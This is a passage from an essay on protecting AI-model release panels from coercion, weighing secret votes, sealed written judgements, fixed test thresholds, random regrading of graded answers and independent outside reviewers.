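A group can choose a design between a secret vote without reasons and an open vote with names, hiding the part of the process that a coercer most wants to check and recording the rest. The designs below rest mostly on reasoning about incentives, because research on coercion-resistant voting has tested elections rather than expert panels.

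Members can write down their judgements independently before they discuss the question, which helps protect them against ordinary social pressure. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people who heard several others give a plainly wrong answer repeated it about a third of the time, but did so far less often when they could write their answers privately. Early written judgements also give investigators something to compare with the final vote. If four of five evaluators first wrote that a model was too dangerous and the panel later cleared it, they may well have had a good reason, but an auditor could ask which argument had persuaded them.

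The written judgements are as useful to a coercer as signed votes. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* notes that sealing votes protects people only until someone opens the votes, after which a patient coercer can check who obeyed. The panel could give the judgements to an outside custodian, who would open them only for a formal investigation and never publish the names.

Fixed criteria reduce how much any vote can change the outcome. Suppose a company decides before testing not to release a model if it gives useful help with more than 2% of 500 dangerous requests. The model helps with 14 of them, or 2.8%. A frightened evaluator can't clear the model by voting differently. Someone would have to change the rule, which colleagues would notice, or reclassify at least four of the 14 answers as harmless.

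A coercer might therefore turn to the people who grade the answers. If an outside reviewer regraded 100 of the 500 answers at random, the sample would include at least one of the four altered answers about 59% of the time. Regrading 250 would raise this to about 94%. A coercer who acts early enough could also press the people writing the criteria to set a weak limit. Tests can miss a danger that nobody thought of when writing the rule, which is a reason to let the panel block a model that passes but not approve one that fails.

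For questions that no fixed rule can settle, the panel could publish its reasons but keep the votes secret. Each member would submit the best arguments on both sides, whatever their own view, and an editor would rewrite them in a common style. Readers could check the arguments against the evidence, but a coercer could not tell who believed what. The rewriting would also remove any phrase that a coercer had dictated. Readers would lose the information about expertise that made the Energy Department's dissent valuable. However, if several members had relevant training, the report could say that an argument came from one of them.

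The editor would have considerable power over the result and could bury an inconvenient argument. Every member should therefore see the final text and be able to report an omission privately to someone outside the panel.

Outside review adds a different kind of protection, because a coercer must then influence a second group as well. The reviewers should work from the raw test results and reach their own conclusion before reading the panel's summary. As with keyholders, the benefit is greatest when the reviewers have a different employer and live under a different government. A company that chooses its reviewers, pays them and decides what they may publish could still pressure them itself.

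Individual reviewers can also work openly even if the panel works in secret. An evaluator whose brother is within reach of a foreign intelligence service may need a hidden vote, while a professor with a secure job and no such ties may be willing to sign a dissent. The company could let reviewers choose, as long as it offers everyone the same choice and never asks why someone stays anonymous.
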